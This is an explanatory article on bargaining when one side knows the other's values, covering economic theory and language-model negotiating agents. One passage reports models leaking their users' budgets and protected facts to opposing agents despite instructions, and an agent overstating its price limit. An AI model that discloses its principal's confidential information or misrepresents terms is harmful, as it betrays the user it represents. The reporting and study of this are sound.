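# When one negotiating agent knows what the other wants: unequal information in bargaining

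## What it means to know the other side's values

In bargaining, two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. Each party usually knows what it wants and has to guess what the other wants. Sometimes only one of them has to guess, and economists have long studied how this affects the deal. The question now matters more in practice because software agents, many of them built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), have begun to negotiate for people and firms.

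*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) introduces the subject with the example of a one-kilogram bag of white rice. The buyer can get the same rice on the open market for $2.00, so has no reason to pay this seller more. The seller can sell it on the open market for $1.00, so has no reason to take less. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would accept before walking away. When price is the only thing at stake, this is a price limit, here $2 for the buyer and $1 for the seller. Any price between the two leaves both parties better off than walking away. The surplus, or total gain available from a deal, is the buyer's limit minus the seller's, which is $1.

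If the talks fail, each party gets its disagreement outcome. Here both go to the open market, and neither gains anything from having met. A party's reservation value depends on that outcome, so it can change even if the party's tastes don't. If a nearby shop starts selling the same rice for $1.60, the buyer's limit drops to $1.60 and the surplus to 60 cents.

A deal is Pareto-efficient when no other deal would make one party better off without harming the other. Every price from $1 to $2 is efficient, since raising the price by ten cents takes ten cents from the buyer and gives it to the seller. Walking away is inefficient because the parties forgo a dollar of gain they could have shared. Efficiency therefore rules out a failed negotiation but doesn't determine the price.

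Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a rule for selecting one deal. Nash set each party's gain from disagreement at zero and proposed that a reasonable solution should be efficient, treat parties in symmetrical positions alike, and stay the same when options the parties would not have chosen are removed. Only the deal that maximises the product of the two gains meets these conditions. At a price *p*, the buyer of the rice gains 2 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 1. The product (2 − *p*)(*p* − 1) is 0.16 at $1.80 and peaks at 0.25 at $1.50, so in simple price bargaining the Nash bargaining solution is an equal split. Nash derived it for idealised bargainers of equal skill, each with "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other".

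Real bargainers seldom have that knowledge. Their limits are private information, meaning each party knows its own but not the other's. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out, parties with private limits cannot even be sure that the limits overlap, so they have to find out by negotiating.

### Priorities, weights and limits

Most deals cover more than a price. A car sale can also turn on the delivery date, the warranty and the trade-in, and it then takes more than one number to describe what a party wants. A value model is such a description: how the party ranks or weighs the possible deals and, if the model is complete, the worst deal it would accept. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, survey two decades of work on programmed negotiators and give the form that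 researchers most often use, a weighted sum:

*u*(deal) = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*e*ₙ

Each *e* scores how good the deal is on one term, each *w* is the weight of that term, and the weights add up to 1. The formula is convenient but somewhat crude, because it can't represent a buyer who cares about the warranty only if the car is old.

"Access to a value model" can mean seeing all of this or very little of it. The least detailed version is a ranking of priorities. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), language models negotiated a ten-term car sale, and the informed ones got a list of the counterpart's priorities sorted into critical, important and flexible. With exact weights, a party also knows how much of one term makes up for a loss on another. A party can learn the other side's reservation value without learning any weights. *Who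 Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition that gives agents even less information about limits, because they learn only whether a mutually profitable price exists.

An uninformed party may still know something about the other side's values. In one version of the rice sale run by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the seller cannot see the buyer's limit but knows that it lies between $2.10 and $3.00, with every value equally likely.

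A barter problem in Nash's paper shows how useful each grade of knowledge is. Bill and Jack each own some goods and have no money. The problem gives a number for how much each of them values each item.

| Item | Owner | Value to Bill | Value to Jack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 |
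| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 |

Suppose Bill sees only Jack's ranking of the items. The book is at the top and the pen and toy are near the bottom, so Bill knows what to offer and what to ask for. But he cannot tell whether the book alone would make up for the pen and the knife, which are together worth 3 to Jack. The ranking would be the same whether Jack valued the book at 4 or at 2.5.

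With a table of exact values, Bill can work out the Nash solution, in which he gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat and receives the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Bill can also work out a harder bargain, in which he gives only the book and the whip for the same three goods. Bill would then gain 16 and Jack 2, which is still better for Jack than no trade. Bill can calculate this because Jack's fallback is to keep what he owns, so the table shows Jack's limit as well as his weights. In a car sale, a dealer may know exactly how a customer weighs colour against warranty but not know the customer's limit, because it depends on what the dealer across the street has offered.

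The example contains both uses of information, value creation (raising the parties' total gain) and value capture (taking a larger share of it). Knowing the other side's weights mainly helps create value, because they show which goods or terms should change hands, while knowing its limit mainly helps capture value. The surplus in the rice sale is $1 at any price, so learning the buyer's limit cannot enlarge it, though it can reassure the seller that a deal is possible. The seller mainly learns that the buyer would still accept $1.95. Suppose the seller can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. An informed seller asks $1.95 and leaves the buyer 5 cents. A seller who has to guess the limit might lose the sale by asking that much, and may ask $1.50 to be safe. The buyer then keeps 50 cents, which is 45 cents more than if the seller had known the limit. Economists call this extra gain an information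 rent.

Advice to human negotiators makes the same distinction. The Harvard Program on Negotiation's *In Business Negotiations, Are You Revealing Enough?* endorses keeping a reservation price hidden but warns against the common mistake of hiding priorities too, because revealing them allows trade-offs that help both sides.

That advice is generally sound, but it is not always safe to follow. In two experiments, *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999) found that negotiators who revealed their preferences did worse as a result. For example, a supplier who learns that a customer cares most about early delivery can charge for it, even if early delivery costs the supplier nothing.

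### Who knows, who knows that they know, and whether it is true

The effect of access also depends on who has it. Seeing the other party's value model gives one side an advantage only if the other side can't do the same. Miceli-Barone and colleagues test all four combinations for price limits: both parties informed, only the buyer, only the seller, and neither. Comparing the one-way cases with the case in which both are informed helps separate the effect of knowing the other side's limit from the effect of knowing more than the other side.

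The seller's best demand also depends on whether the buyer knows what the seller knows. Suppose the seller of the rice has seen the buyer's $2 limit. A buyer who is unaware of this may claim to have only $1.30 to spend, and the seller can safely ignore the claim. A buyer who is aware of it will not bother pleading, and may refuse anything above $1.50 out of a sense of fairness or take the money elsewhere. A fact is common knowledge when both parties know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Theorists often assume that preferences are common knowledge, but Baarslag and colleagues note that this is difficult in practice because parties who fear exploitation try not to share anything.

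Finally, the information may be wrong. An agent's estimate of its counterpart's value model, whether learned or given, is called an opponent model. A seller that overestimates the buyer's limit at $2.40 may hold out for $2.20 and lose the sale. If it underestimates the limit at $1.60, it will probably make the sale but get less than it could have. An agent with the wrong weights gives up things that the counterpart never wanted.

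### How an AI agent might gain access

The simplest way for an agent to learn the other side's values is to be told. The counterpart may volunteer its priorities, or an experimenter may write them into the agent's instructions, as Cosentino and colleagues did. But information the counterpart volunteers can be misleading. In one negotiation reported by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, a seller whose true limit was $1.29 presented $1.95, about 50% more, as a fair price.

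An agent can also infer a value model from offers. A counterpart that repeatedly concedes on colour but never on price probably cares more about price. Offers can reveal limits too. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, imagines a customer, Alice, whose agent is negotiating a health insurance premium with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950, and the shrinking steps point to the budget although the agent never states it. Rani trained three standard prediction programs on simulated negotiations with budgets between $2,000 and $8,000. They estimated the budget to within a narrow margin 82 to 83 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for always guessing the average. Those figures probably overstate how well the method would work more generally, because every simulated buyer followed the same kind of formula,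 which climbs steadily towards the budget and reaches it in the last round. A less regular negotiator would be harder to predict.

A third way to learn the other side's values is through leaks, which language models are prone to. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rental negotiation in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and lease constraints to the other side. The paper also measures how much of a user's exploitable information an opponent could recover from a single reply, weighting more damaging items more heavily. By this measure, GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3 percent. Explicit instructions to withhold information don't reliably prevent leaks. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) told older models exactly which facts to protect in group negotiations, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still revealed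 about half of them, wholly or in part.

A single company may also serve both sides. In December 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Claude agents then represented all of them in an office market, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that they closed 186 deals. Anthropic does not report that any agent saw another's instructions, but one provider had collected the wishes of both buyers and sellers. In such an arrangement, only the provider's own design keeps each side's information from the other.

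The last way to learn the other side's values is to read the other agent itself, which has no close parallel among people. In open-source game theory, the subject of *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), players commit to computer programs whose actions can depend on the opponent's program. If a buyer's program contains an instruction to accept any price up to $2, anyone who reads it learns the buyer's limit. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models predict and classify the strategies in such programs. Language models are much harder to read than these programs, but an agent with access to its counterpart's model could try out offers on a copy before making them.

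### Deal, total gain and division

However one side gets access to the other's values, that access can change three outcomes: whether the parties reach a deal, how much they gain together, and how they divide the gain. In the rice sale, the parties gain $1 in total if they reach a deal and nothing if they don't, so the first two outcomes change together. The price determines the division. Miceli-Barone and colleagues measure the division as the seller's gain minus the buyer's, which equals twice the price minus the sum of the two sides' price limits. At $1.80, the seller gains 60 cents more than the buyer.

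When a deal has several terms, two parties can agree and still miss much of the possible gain. If Bill and Jack swapped only the book for the toy, Bill would gain 2 and Jack 3, compared with 12 and 5 in the Nash solution. Adding their gains requires a common unit, but Nash regarded each person's scale as arbitrary, so Bill's 12 and Jack's 5 have no meaningful sum. Cosentino and colleagues instead score each side from 0 at its walk-away point to 1 at its ideal deal, then add the scores. This is a workable convention, but it treats the two ideals as equally valuable.

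Some measures combine how often the agents reach a deal with how evenly they split the surplus. For price bargaining, Erdogan and colleagues use a version of Nash's product that gives an equal split a score of 1 and a failed negotiation a score of 0. A lower average could come from fewer deals or from more lopsided ones, which are very different results for the informed side. A rice seller who always demands $1.90 takes 90 percent of the surplus in every completed sale. If half the buyers refuse, the seller averages 45 cents, less than the 50 cents from a guaranteed sale at $1.50.

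## Theory: what an informed bargainer should gain

A seller who doesn't know the most a buyer will pay (the buyer's limit, or value) has to weigh a higher price against a better chance of a sale. Economists have worked out how much the seller would gain by knowing the limit. In their standard example, the seller has no costs, so any price above zero is a gain. The buyer's limit is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the seller makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

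The buyer accepts a price *p* if it values the good at *p* or more. That happens with probability 1 − *p*, so the seller expects to earn *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 1/4 when the price is 1/2. Half of all buyers accept that price. They value the good at 3/4 on average, so their average gain is 1/4, which makes the buyer's expected gain 1/8. The other half refuse, although the good is worth 1/4 to them on average and costs the seller nothing, so the parties forgo another 1/8. The seller's earnings, the buyer's gain and the forgone gain add up to 1/2, the average value of the good.

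A seller who knows the buyer's value asks for that value, or slightly less, and always makes the sale. Its expected gain doubles to 1/2. Half of the increase would otherwise have gone to the buyer, and the other half comes from sales that an uninformed seller would have missed. This information therefore raises the total gain from 3/8 to 1/2 and leaves the buyer with nothing.

The buyer's lost 1/8 was its information rent. A buyer with a value of 0.8 keeps 0.3 because it can behave exactly like a buyer with a value of 0.5, and the blind seller can't tell them apart. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a general rule that covers this case. If *P*(*t*) is the probability that a buyer with value *t* gets the good, then a buyer with value *v* expects to gain

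*U*(*v*) = *U*(0) + ∫₀ᵛ *P*(*t*) d*t*

The gain grows with the buyer's value because a buyer can imitate one whose value is slightly lower. At a price of 1/2, *P* is 0 for values below 1/2 and 1 for values above it, so a buyer who trades gets a rent of *v* − 1/2. The blind seller turns away buyers it could profitably serve because, under the formula, selling to low-value buyers more often would raise the rent of every buyer with a higher value.

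Knowing the buyer's limit does not always lead to more sales, however. Suppose a rice seller with a limit of $1 faces a buyer whose limit lies between $2.10 and $3.00, again with every value equally likely. An uninformed seller does best by offering $2.10, since any higher price loses more in missed sales than it brings in. The buyer always accepts that offer and gains 45 cents on average. An informed seller captures those 45 cents, but the combined gain of buyer and seller stays the same.

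### Knowledge without the final offer

If the buyer makes the final offer in the first example, it offers a price just above zero, and the seller accepts because refusing would bring nothing. Knowing that the buyer would have paid 0.8 doesn't help a seller who can only say yes or no, at least if the seller accepts any gain, however small. It also doesn't help if the buyer has to keep making offers until one succeeds. Ausubel and colleagues report that this repeated-offer game has only one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own), and in it the buyer always offers the seller's cost.

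The same advantage exists when both parties are unsure of each other's limits. In *First-Offer Bargains*, Samuelson (1980) showed that the right to make the first and final offer always helps the party that holds it.

Between these extremes, the parties may share the surplus. Myatt and Rasmusen (2011), in *Posted Prices vs. Haggling*, object that textbook accounts of perfect price discrimination, in which a monopolist charges each customer the most they will pay, implicitly assume that the monopolist can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. If it must instead split the surplus equally with each customer, and every unit costs it the same, it earns more than it would from the best single price when the demand curve is convex and less when the curve is concave. It earns the same when the curve is a straight line, as it is when values are uniform. In the example, an informed seller who splits the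 surplus averages 1/4, the same as an uninformed seller who asks 1/2. The buyer does better with the informed seller because no sale falls through.

| Who sets the price | Does the seller know the buyer's value? | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Gain forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes the final offer | No | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Seller makes the final offer | Yes | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
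| The parties split the surplus equally | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Buyer makes the final offer | Yes or no | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds that a party that can dictate the rules of the negotiation, but does not know what its counterpart would get by walking away, generally cannot take the whole surplus. This holds even if the party has private information closely correlated with the counterpart's fallback, provided that information never completely rules out any possibility. The counterpart therefore keeps some of the surplus even when the other party can estimate its limit well.

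### When both limits are private

In the examples so far, the buyer has known the seller's cost. More often, neither side knows the other's limit, so neither can be sure that a deal is possible. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can guarantee every sale that would benefit both sides. The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and any other set of rules, provided the parties bargain in their own interest, are free to walk away and get no outside subsidy.

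Suppose the seller's cost *s* and the buyer's value *v* are drawn independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. A mediator wants the good to change hands whenever *v* exceeds *s*, and so needs both parties to report their limits honestly. The mediator can get honest reports by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each party's report then affects whether the sale happens but not the price that party faces, so lying can't help.

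Each party now gains *v* − *s*, the whole surplus, but the sale creates that surplus only once, so the mediator has to make up the difference. This averages 1/6, as much as all the worthwhile trades are worth. The mediator can't recover the money with an entry fee, because a buyer with a value near 0 or a seller with a cost near 1 expects to gain almost nothing and would stay away. Ausubel and colleagues show that any other procedure producing the same trades would give the parties the same expected gains, apart from fixed fees, and so would run the same deficit.

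The theorem makes several assumptions that real negotiations may not meet. It assumes that the parties can't be sure a deal is possible. If everyone knows that one is, a fixed price can be enough, as $2 always is for the rice seller with a limit of $1 and the buyer with a limit of at least $2.10. The theorem also assumes that the limits can take any value within their ranges. Myerson and Satterthwaite give the example of a seller whose cost is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where the rule "sell at 2 if both agree" produces every worthwhile trade. A third assumption is that the two limits are independent, and correlation between them can make efficient trade possible. Finally, the original proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a party however rich it is. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops that assumption and finds natural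 cases in which two privately informed parties can trade efficiently.

For the uniform case, the smallest possible loss is fairly modest. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which both parties submit sealed offers. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they don't trade. With both limits uniform between 0 and 1, one equilibrium has the parties offer

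seller: 2*s*/3 + 1/4  buyer: 2*v*/3 + 1/12

Suppose the seller's cost is 0.3. A buyer with a value of 0.9 offers about 0.68, the seller asks 0.45, and they trade at about 0.57. A buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only 0.42, so the sale fails although it would have created a surplus of 0.2. In general, the parties trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. They trade with probability 9/32, and the surplus averages 1/2 when they do, so the expected gain is 9/64. This is about 84 percent of the maximum possible gain of 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure does better in this case.

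Even that figure holds only if the parties obey the rules when no deal is allowed, which can take unusual self-restraint. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that 7 times in 32, the sealed offers reveal a worthwhile deal that the rules forbid. The parties then have an obvious reason to ignore the rules and keep talking, and if they expect to do so, they will make different offers from the start. Theorists have therefore had to model repeated offers separately. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* tests language models on a version with several rounds.

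One-way access leaves only one limit hidden. If the seller sees *v* and makes the final offer, it asks for *v* whenever that covers its cost. Every worthwhile sale happens, and the seller takes the whole expected gain of 1/6. If the buyer makes the final offer, the seller's access has no effect. The buyer's best offer is *v*/2, and the expected total gain is 1/8, which is lower than in the midpoint procedure without access.

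The midpoint procedure gives a less extreme result. Suppose the seller secretly sees *v* while the buyer goes on bidding as before. The seller can then work out the buyer's bid and ask for exactly that amount whenever it exceeds *s*. If buyers with values below 1/4, who never traded before, bid their values, the seller's expected gain rises from about 0.070 to 0.104, and the buyer's falls from 0.070 to 0.055. The total rises to about 95 percent of what is possible, because the seller no longer loses worthwhile trades by asking for more than the buyer bids. A buyer who suspected the access would bid differently, which is one way the access can backfire.

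Competition reduces what a trader can gain from knowing a counterpart's limit, because traders have little room to hide their limits when there are many rivals on both sides. Ausubel and colleagues cite a result for markets with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, in which each trader's misstatement of its limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*m* and the total loss in proportion to 1/*m*².

### When the limit reveals the quality of the good

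The seller's limit sometimes contains information about what the good is worth to the buyer. The owner of a used car knows how reliable it is and will sell a good one only for a high price. Suppose the seller's limit *s* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the car is always worth 1.5*s* to the buyer. Every car should then change hands, because the buyer values it more than the seller does. But if a buyer who doesn't know *s* offers 0.6, only sellers with limits up to 0.6 accept. Their cars are worth an average of 0.3 to them and 0.45 to the buyer, who therefore overpays on average. The same is true of any other positive offer.

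*Bargaining under asymmetric information* (Samuelson, 1984) and work by Roger Myerson published a year later established which procedures are feasible in such cases. In this example, their condition rules out trade under any procedure. For every car to sell, the buyer would have to value it at least twice as highly as the seller does.

A buyer who can see the seller's limit also learns the quality of the car. All the cars can then be sold, for an average total gain of 1/4, whereas without this access none would be sold. If the buyer makes the final offer, it can keep the entire gain, but the seller is no worse off than without a sale. This is a stronger case for access than the original example, in which the informed seller gained partly at the buyer's expense.

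### Offers and counteroffers

Most negotiations involve more than one offer. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) analyses two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a known surplus, and who each prefer to receive the same share sooner. In the most common version, a gain in the next round is worth only a fraction δ of the same gain today. This fraction is called the discount factor, and it is close to 1 for a patient party.

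The division follows from a short calculation. Let *x* be the share that a proposer can expect. A responder who refuses will be the proposer in the next round and will get *x* then, which is worth δ*x* today. The current proposer therefore has to offer δ*x* and keeps the rest, so *x* = 1 − δ*x*, which gives

*x* = 1/(1 + δ)

When both parties have a discount factor δ of 0.9, the proposer gets about 53 percent and the responder 47 percent. Crawford (2013) notes in *Behavioural Economics* that the shares approach an equal split as both parties become more patient, which matches the Nash bargaining solution. If they are not equally patient, the more patient one does better. A proposer with a δ of 0.9 gets about 71 percent against a responder with a δ of 0.8, but only 36 percent if the two swap discount factors. Rubinstein also considered the case where each round of delay costs each party a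 fixed sum, in which a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything.

A buyer whose value the seller knows exactly does much better here than when facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer can refuse and make a counteroffer, so a patient buyer keeps about half the surplus. The formulas also show that a buyer's patience is worth knowing as well as the buyer's limit, because two buyers with the same limit can settle for quite different prices if one of them is in a hurry.

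But secrecy can be worth even more when the seller makes repeated offers. Suppose the seller with no costs can make a new offer after every refusal. If the buyer turns down 1/2, the seller may infer that the buyer's value is below 1/2 and lower the price to 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.7 who foresees this will refuse 1/2 and wait, so the seller is in effect competing with its own future offers. In 1972 the economist Ronald Coase argued that a monopolist selling a durable good would lose its monopoly power if it could change its price quickly enough, an idea now known as the Coase conjecture.

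Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 12*, gives a solution for uniform values in which the seller's first price is

√(1 − δ) · (1 − √(1 − δ)) / δ

This price is close to 1/2 when δ is near 0, since the parties then care only about the current round. It falls to 0.24 at δ = 0.9 and 0.09 at δ = 0.99. At 0.99 the seller expects to earn about 0.045 and the buyer about 0.43, and the small remainder is lost to delay. A seller who sees the buyer's value and makes all the offers still earns the full 1/2, because the buyer gains nothing by waiting. Access is therefore worth about 0.455 to this seller, compared with 1/4 when the seller could make only one offer. It is worth more here because an uninformed seller earns much less when it cannot commit to a price, while an informed seller earns 1/2 in both cases.

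The Coase conjecture holds less generally than this calculation may suggest. If even the least eager buyer values the good at clearly more than the seller's cost, prices fall almost immediately to that buyer's value in every equilibrium. In the uniform example, where values go down to zero, the proof also requires that buyers respond only to the current price, not to earlier ones. Without that assumption, there are other equilibria in which a patient seller can earn almost anything between zero and the 1/4 it would get from one final offer. Outside options can also overturn the result. If buyers can get something of value elsewhere, those unwilling to pay the first price leave at once. The seller then has nobody left to cut the price for, so it can keep charging the single-offer price. A blind seller may therefore hold its price firm when an online shopper has ten other sellers to choose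 from.

When the buyer can make counteroffers too, its behaviour may reveal its value. In *Sequential bargaining under asymmetric information* (Grossman and Perry, 1986), the seller does not know the buyer's value and the two take turns making offers. Buyers with a lot to gain accept the seller's first offer, and those with a moderate amount to gain make a counteroffer that the seller accepts. Buyers with little to gain make an offer they know the seller will refuse, and the process starts again. Delay by the buyer is therefore evidence of a low value. This solution does not exist when the parties are very patient, as Ausubel and colleagues point out, and that is the case most relevant to quick electronic offers.

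Another solution, which Ausubel and Raymond Deneckere published in 1998, applies when both parties are patient and the buyer has one of two possible values. Whether its value is high or low, the buyer keeps making offers that the seller is sure to refuse until the seller is convinced that the value is low. The two sides then settle as though it were low. Suppose the value is either 1 or 0.2. A buyer whose value is 1 pays about 0.1 if the seller cannot see the value and about 0.5 if the seller can. This buyer therefore pays about 0.4 more when its value is known, even though it can make counteroffers in both cases.

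Theory predicts a short delay for parties this patient, but language models seem to take longer. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports an average of 2.98 rounds in a related game where the equilibrium takes 1.25.

### A deal with two terms

*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) adds just one asset to the classical models, and each party's private information already has three dimensions. But a simple deal with two terms is enough to measure the difference between knowing the other side's weights and knowing its limit.

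Let a buyer and a seller negotiate over price and delivery. The buyer scores *x* on price and *y* on delivery, both between 0 and 1, and the seller scores whatever is left. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.3 and delivery a weight of 0.7, while the seller's weights are 0.8 and 0.2:

buyer's total = 0.3*x* + 0.7*y*

seller's total = 0.8(1 − *x*) + 0.2(1 − *y*)

Parties who know only their own weights may settle for the middle on both terms, which gives each a total of 0.5. If either knows both sets of weights, it can suggest that the seller get its way on price and the buyer on delivery. That deal raises the buyer's total to 0.7 and the seller's to 0.8. Neither has to know the other's limit to find it.

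Suppose the seller would walk away from any deal worth less than 0.3 to it. A buyer who knows this and can make the final offer will keep its favourable delivery terms and push the price down until the seller is left with 0.3. This happens at *x* = 0.625, where the buyer's total is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.625, or about 0.89. Compared with the previous deal, the buyer gains 0.19 and the seller loses 0.50. This deal is still Pareto-efficient, since the seller could do better only at the buyer's expense. But the buyer's extra gain comes from the price, which matters little to the buyer and a great deal to the seller.

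The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over walking away, which rules out the harder bargain. If the buyer's limit is also 0.3, the deal with totals of 0.7 and 0.8 gives gains of 0.4 and 0.5, for a product of 0.20. Meeting in the middle gives a product of 0.04, and the harder bargain gives 0 because the seller gains nothing.

A buyer who knows the weights but not the limit may choose the more generous deal out of self-interest. Suppose it believes the seller's limit is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.8. If it keeps the best delivery terms and also demands *x* on price, the seller accepts with probability 1 − *x*, so the buyer's expected gain over its own limit is (0.4 + 0.3*x*)(1 − *x*). The buyer does best by demanding nothing on price, which leaves the seller with 0.8 and gives the buyer an expected gain of 0.40. Demanding 0.625, which would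 have been safe had it known the true limit, reduces that gain to 0.22. If the buyer knew the limit was between 0.3 and 0.4, its best offer would leave the seller with 0.4 and give the buyer 0.85, nearly as much as it could get by knowing the limit exactly.

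## Theory: when knowing more hurts the knower or both sides

Free information can't hurt a person who decides alone, because that person can ignore it and act as before. Erdogan and colleagues credit the point to work that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. Let *u*(*a*, *v*) be the payoff from choosing *a* when the unknown fact is *v*, and let E stand for the average over all possible values of *v*. Then

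max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *v*)] ≤ E[max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *v*)]

On the left, the person makes one choice to cover every case, while on the right they see *v* and choose separately each time. For the seller who makes one final offer to a buyer with a value between 0 and 1, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 1/2.

The inequality rests on the assumption that each choice has the same payoff whether or not the person is informed. That is true for this seller, because the buyer is already in the shop and can only accept or refuse. It stops being true when the buyer can respond to knowing that the seller will be informed. The seller then can't solve the problem by ignoring the information, because the buyer has already reacted to the seller having it.

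### The buyer who stays at home

Suppose the buyer must spend 0.1 on travel to reach the seller, and learns only on arrival how much it values the good. If the seller can't see the buyer's value, the seller will ask a price of 1/2, and the buyer expects to gain 1/8 from the sale. That exceeds 0.1, so the buyer makes the trip. The seller earns 1/4 on average.

If the buyer knows that the seller will see how much the buyer values the good, it expects to pay that full value and lose the 0.1 it spends on travel. It therefore stays at home, and both sides get nothing. Any positive travel cost has this effect.

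The example assumes that the seller can't commit to a price in advance. A seller that could commit to never charging more than 1/2 would earn more if it knew each buyer's value than if it didn't. It would still charge 1/2 to buyers who valued the good at more than that, and it would also sell to the others at whatever the good was worth to them.

| What the seller sees | Does the buyer visit? | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain |
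|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 0.25 | 0.025 |
| The buyer's value, and the buyer knows this | No | 0 | 0 |
| The buyer's value, in secret | Yes | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| The buyer's value, with a binding price ceiling of 1/2 | Yes | 0.375 | 0.025 |

The secret case shows that the seller loses because the buyer expects it to look. A seller that looks does very well if the buyer doesn't suspect it, so the buyer has little reason to trust a mere promise not to look. A buyer who thinks the seller will look with probability *q* expects to gain (1 − *q*)/8 from the sale, so it travels only if *q* is at most 20 percent. An honest seller may therefore lose the visit if it can't prove its ignorance.

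The result also depends on the buyer not knowing its value before setting out. If buyers knew their values and expected a price of 1/2, only those with values of at least 0.6 would come. The seller would realise this and ask 0.6, so buyers with values below 0.7 would stay away, and so on until nobody came. The seller could prevent this by committing to a price, but not by remaining ignorant of the buyer's value.

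### Weakness and ignorance as commitments

The uninformed seller does well here because it can't tailor its price to the buyer. The economist Thomas Schelling made a more general argument of this kind in a 1956 essay. His later *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* quotes the essay's central idea, that constraining an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself".

The argument starts from the premise that bargaining has no natural stopping place. In the rice sale, the seller will accept as little as $1 and the buyer will pay as much as $2. A seller holding out for $1.50 would rather take $1.45 than lose the sale, and a buyer who knows the seller's limit knows this. But the buyer would rather pay $1.55 than go without, and the seller knows that too. Since each side's willingness to hold out depends on what it expects the other to do, a party can settle the price by making itself unable to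 concede. Suppose the buyer signs a contract to pay a friend $5 if it pays more than $1.05 for the rice, and shows the contract to the seller. The seller's best reply is to sell at $1.05.

This tactic works only if the seller learns about the contract in time. A seller who can't receive messages will keep asking $1.50. If the buyer knows the seller can't be reached, the buyer won't sign, because signing would lose the sale. The seller then makes 50 cents, instead of the 5 cents a seller who learned about the contract would make.

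An online essay on Schelling's book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, illustrates how knowing more can hurt the knower with two parachutists who land apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can transmit but not receive. That parachutist announces their location and stays there, so the other has to do all the climbing.

Such tactics work only if the other side knows about the ignorance. A parachutist whose radio can't receive messages gains nothing from that if it can't send them either. The ignorance also has to be hard to undo. A seller who could secretly read the contract would want to, and a buyer who suspected this would sign it. If both sides bind themselves, one to pay at most $1.05 and the other to accept at least $1.95, they lose the deal. And a seller who can't adjust its price will lose customers whose limit is $1.40. Ignorance helps only if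 the other side's restraint is worth more than those lost sales.

*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (2011) reports an experiment confirming Schelling's conjecture that ignorance can be a strength. In tests by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, uninformed language models also took the larger share, but apparently because they opened with bolder offers, not because they chose to stay ignorant.

### Doubt about what the other side knows

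A buyer may be unsure whether the seller knows the buyer's value. Feinberg and Skrzypacz (2005), in *Uncertainty About Uncertainty and Delay in Bargaining*, show that this doubt can delay a deal that both sides know is worthwhile.

In Feinberg and Skrzypacz's model, a seller with no costs makes a new offer after every refusal, and the buyer's value is either high or low, say 1 or 0.2. If the buyer knows that the seller is uninformed, and offers come quickly, the price drops to 0.2 almost at once, for the reasons behind the Coase conjecture. If the buyer knows that the seller has seen a value of 1, the seller asks for 1 and the buyer pays it. The parties agree quickly in both cases. Feinberg and Skrzypacz then make the buyer unsure whether the seller knows the buyer's value.

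Some agreements must come late, however fast the parties can exchange offers. If all agreements were quick, an informed seller would soon get a price close to 1 from a high-value buyer, and an uninformed seller could get nearly 1 too by briefly imitating an informed one. But a high-value buyer could hold out briefly, pass for a low-value one, and buy from the uninformed seller at 0.2, for a gain of 0.8. When an uninformed seller met a high-value buyer, their gains would have to total nearly 1.8, which is impossible because the sale creates only 1.

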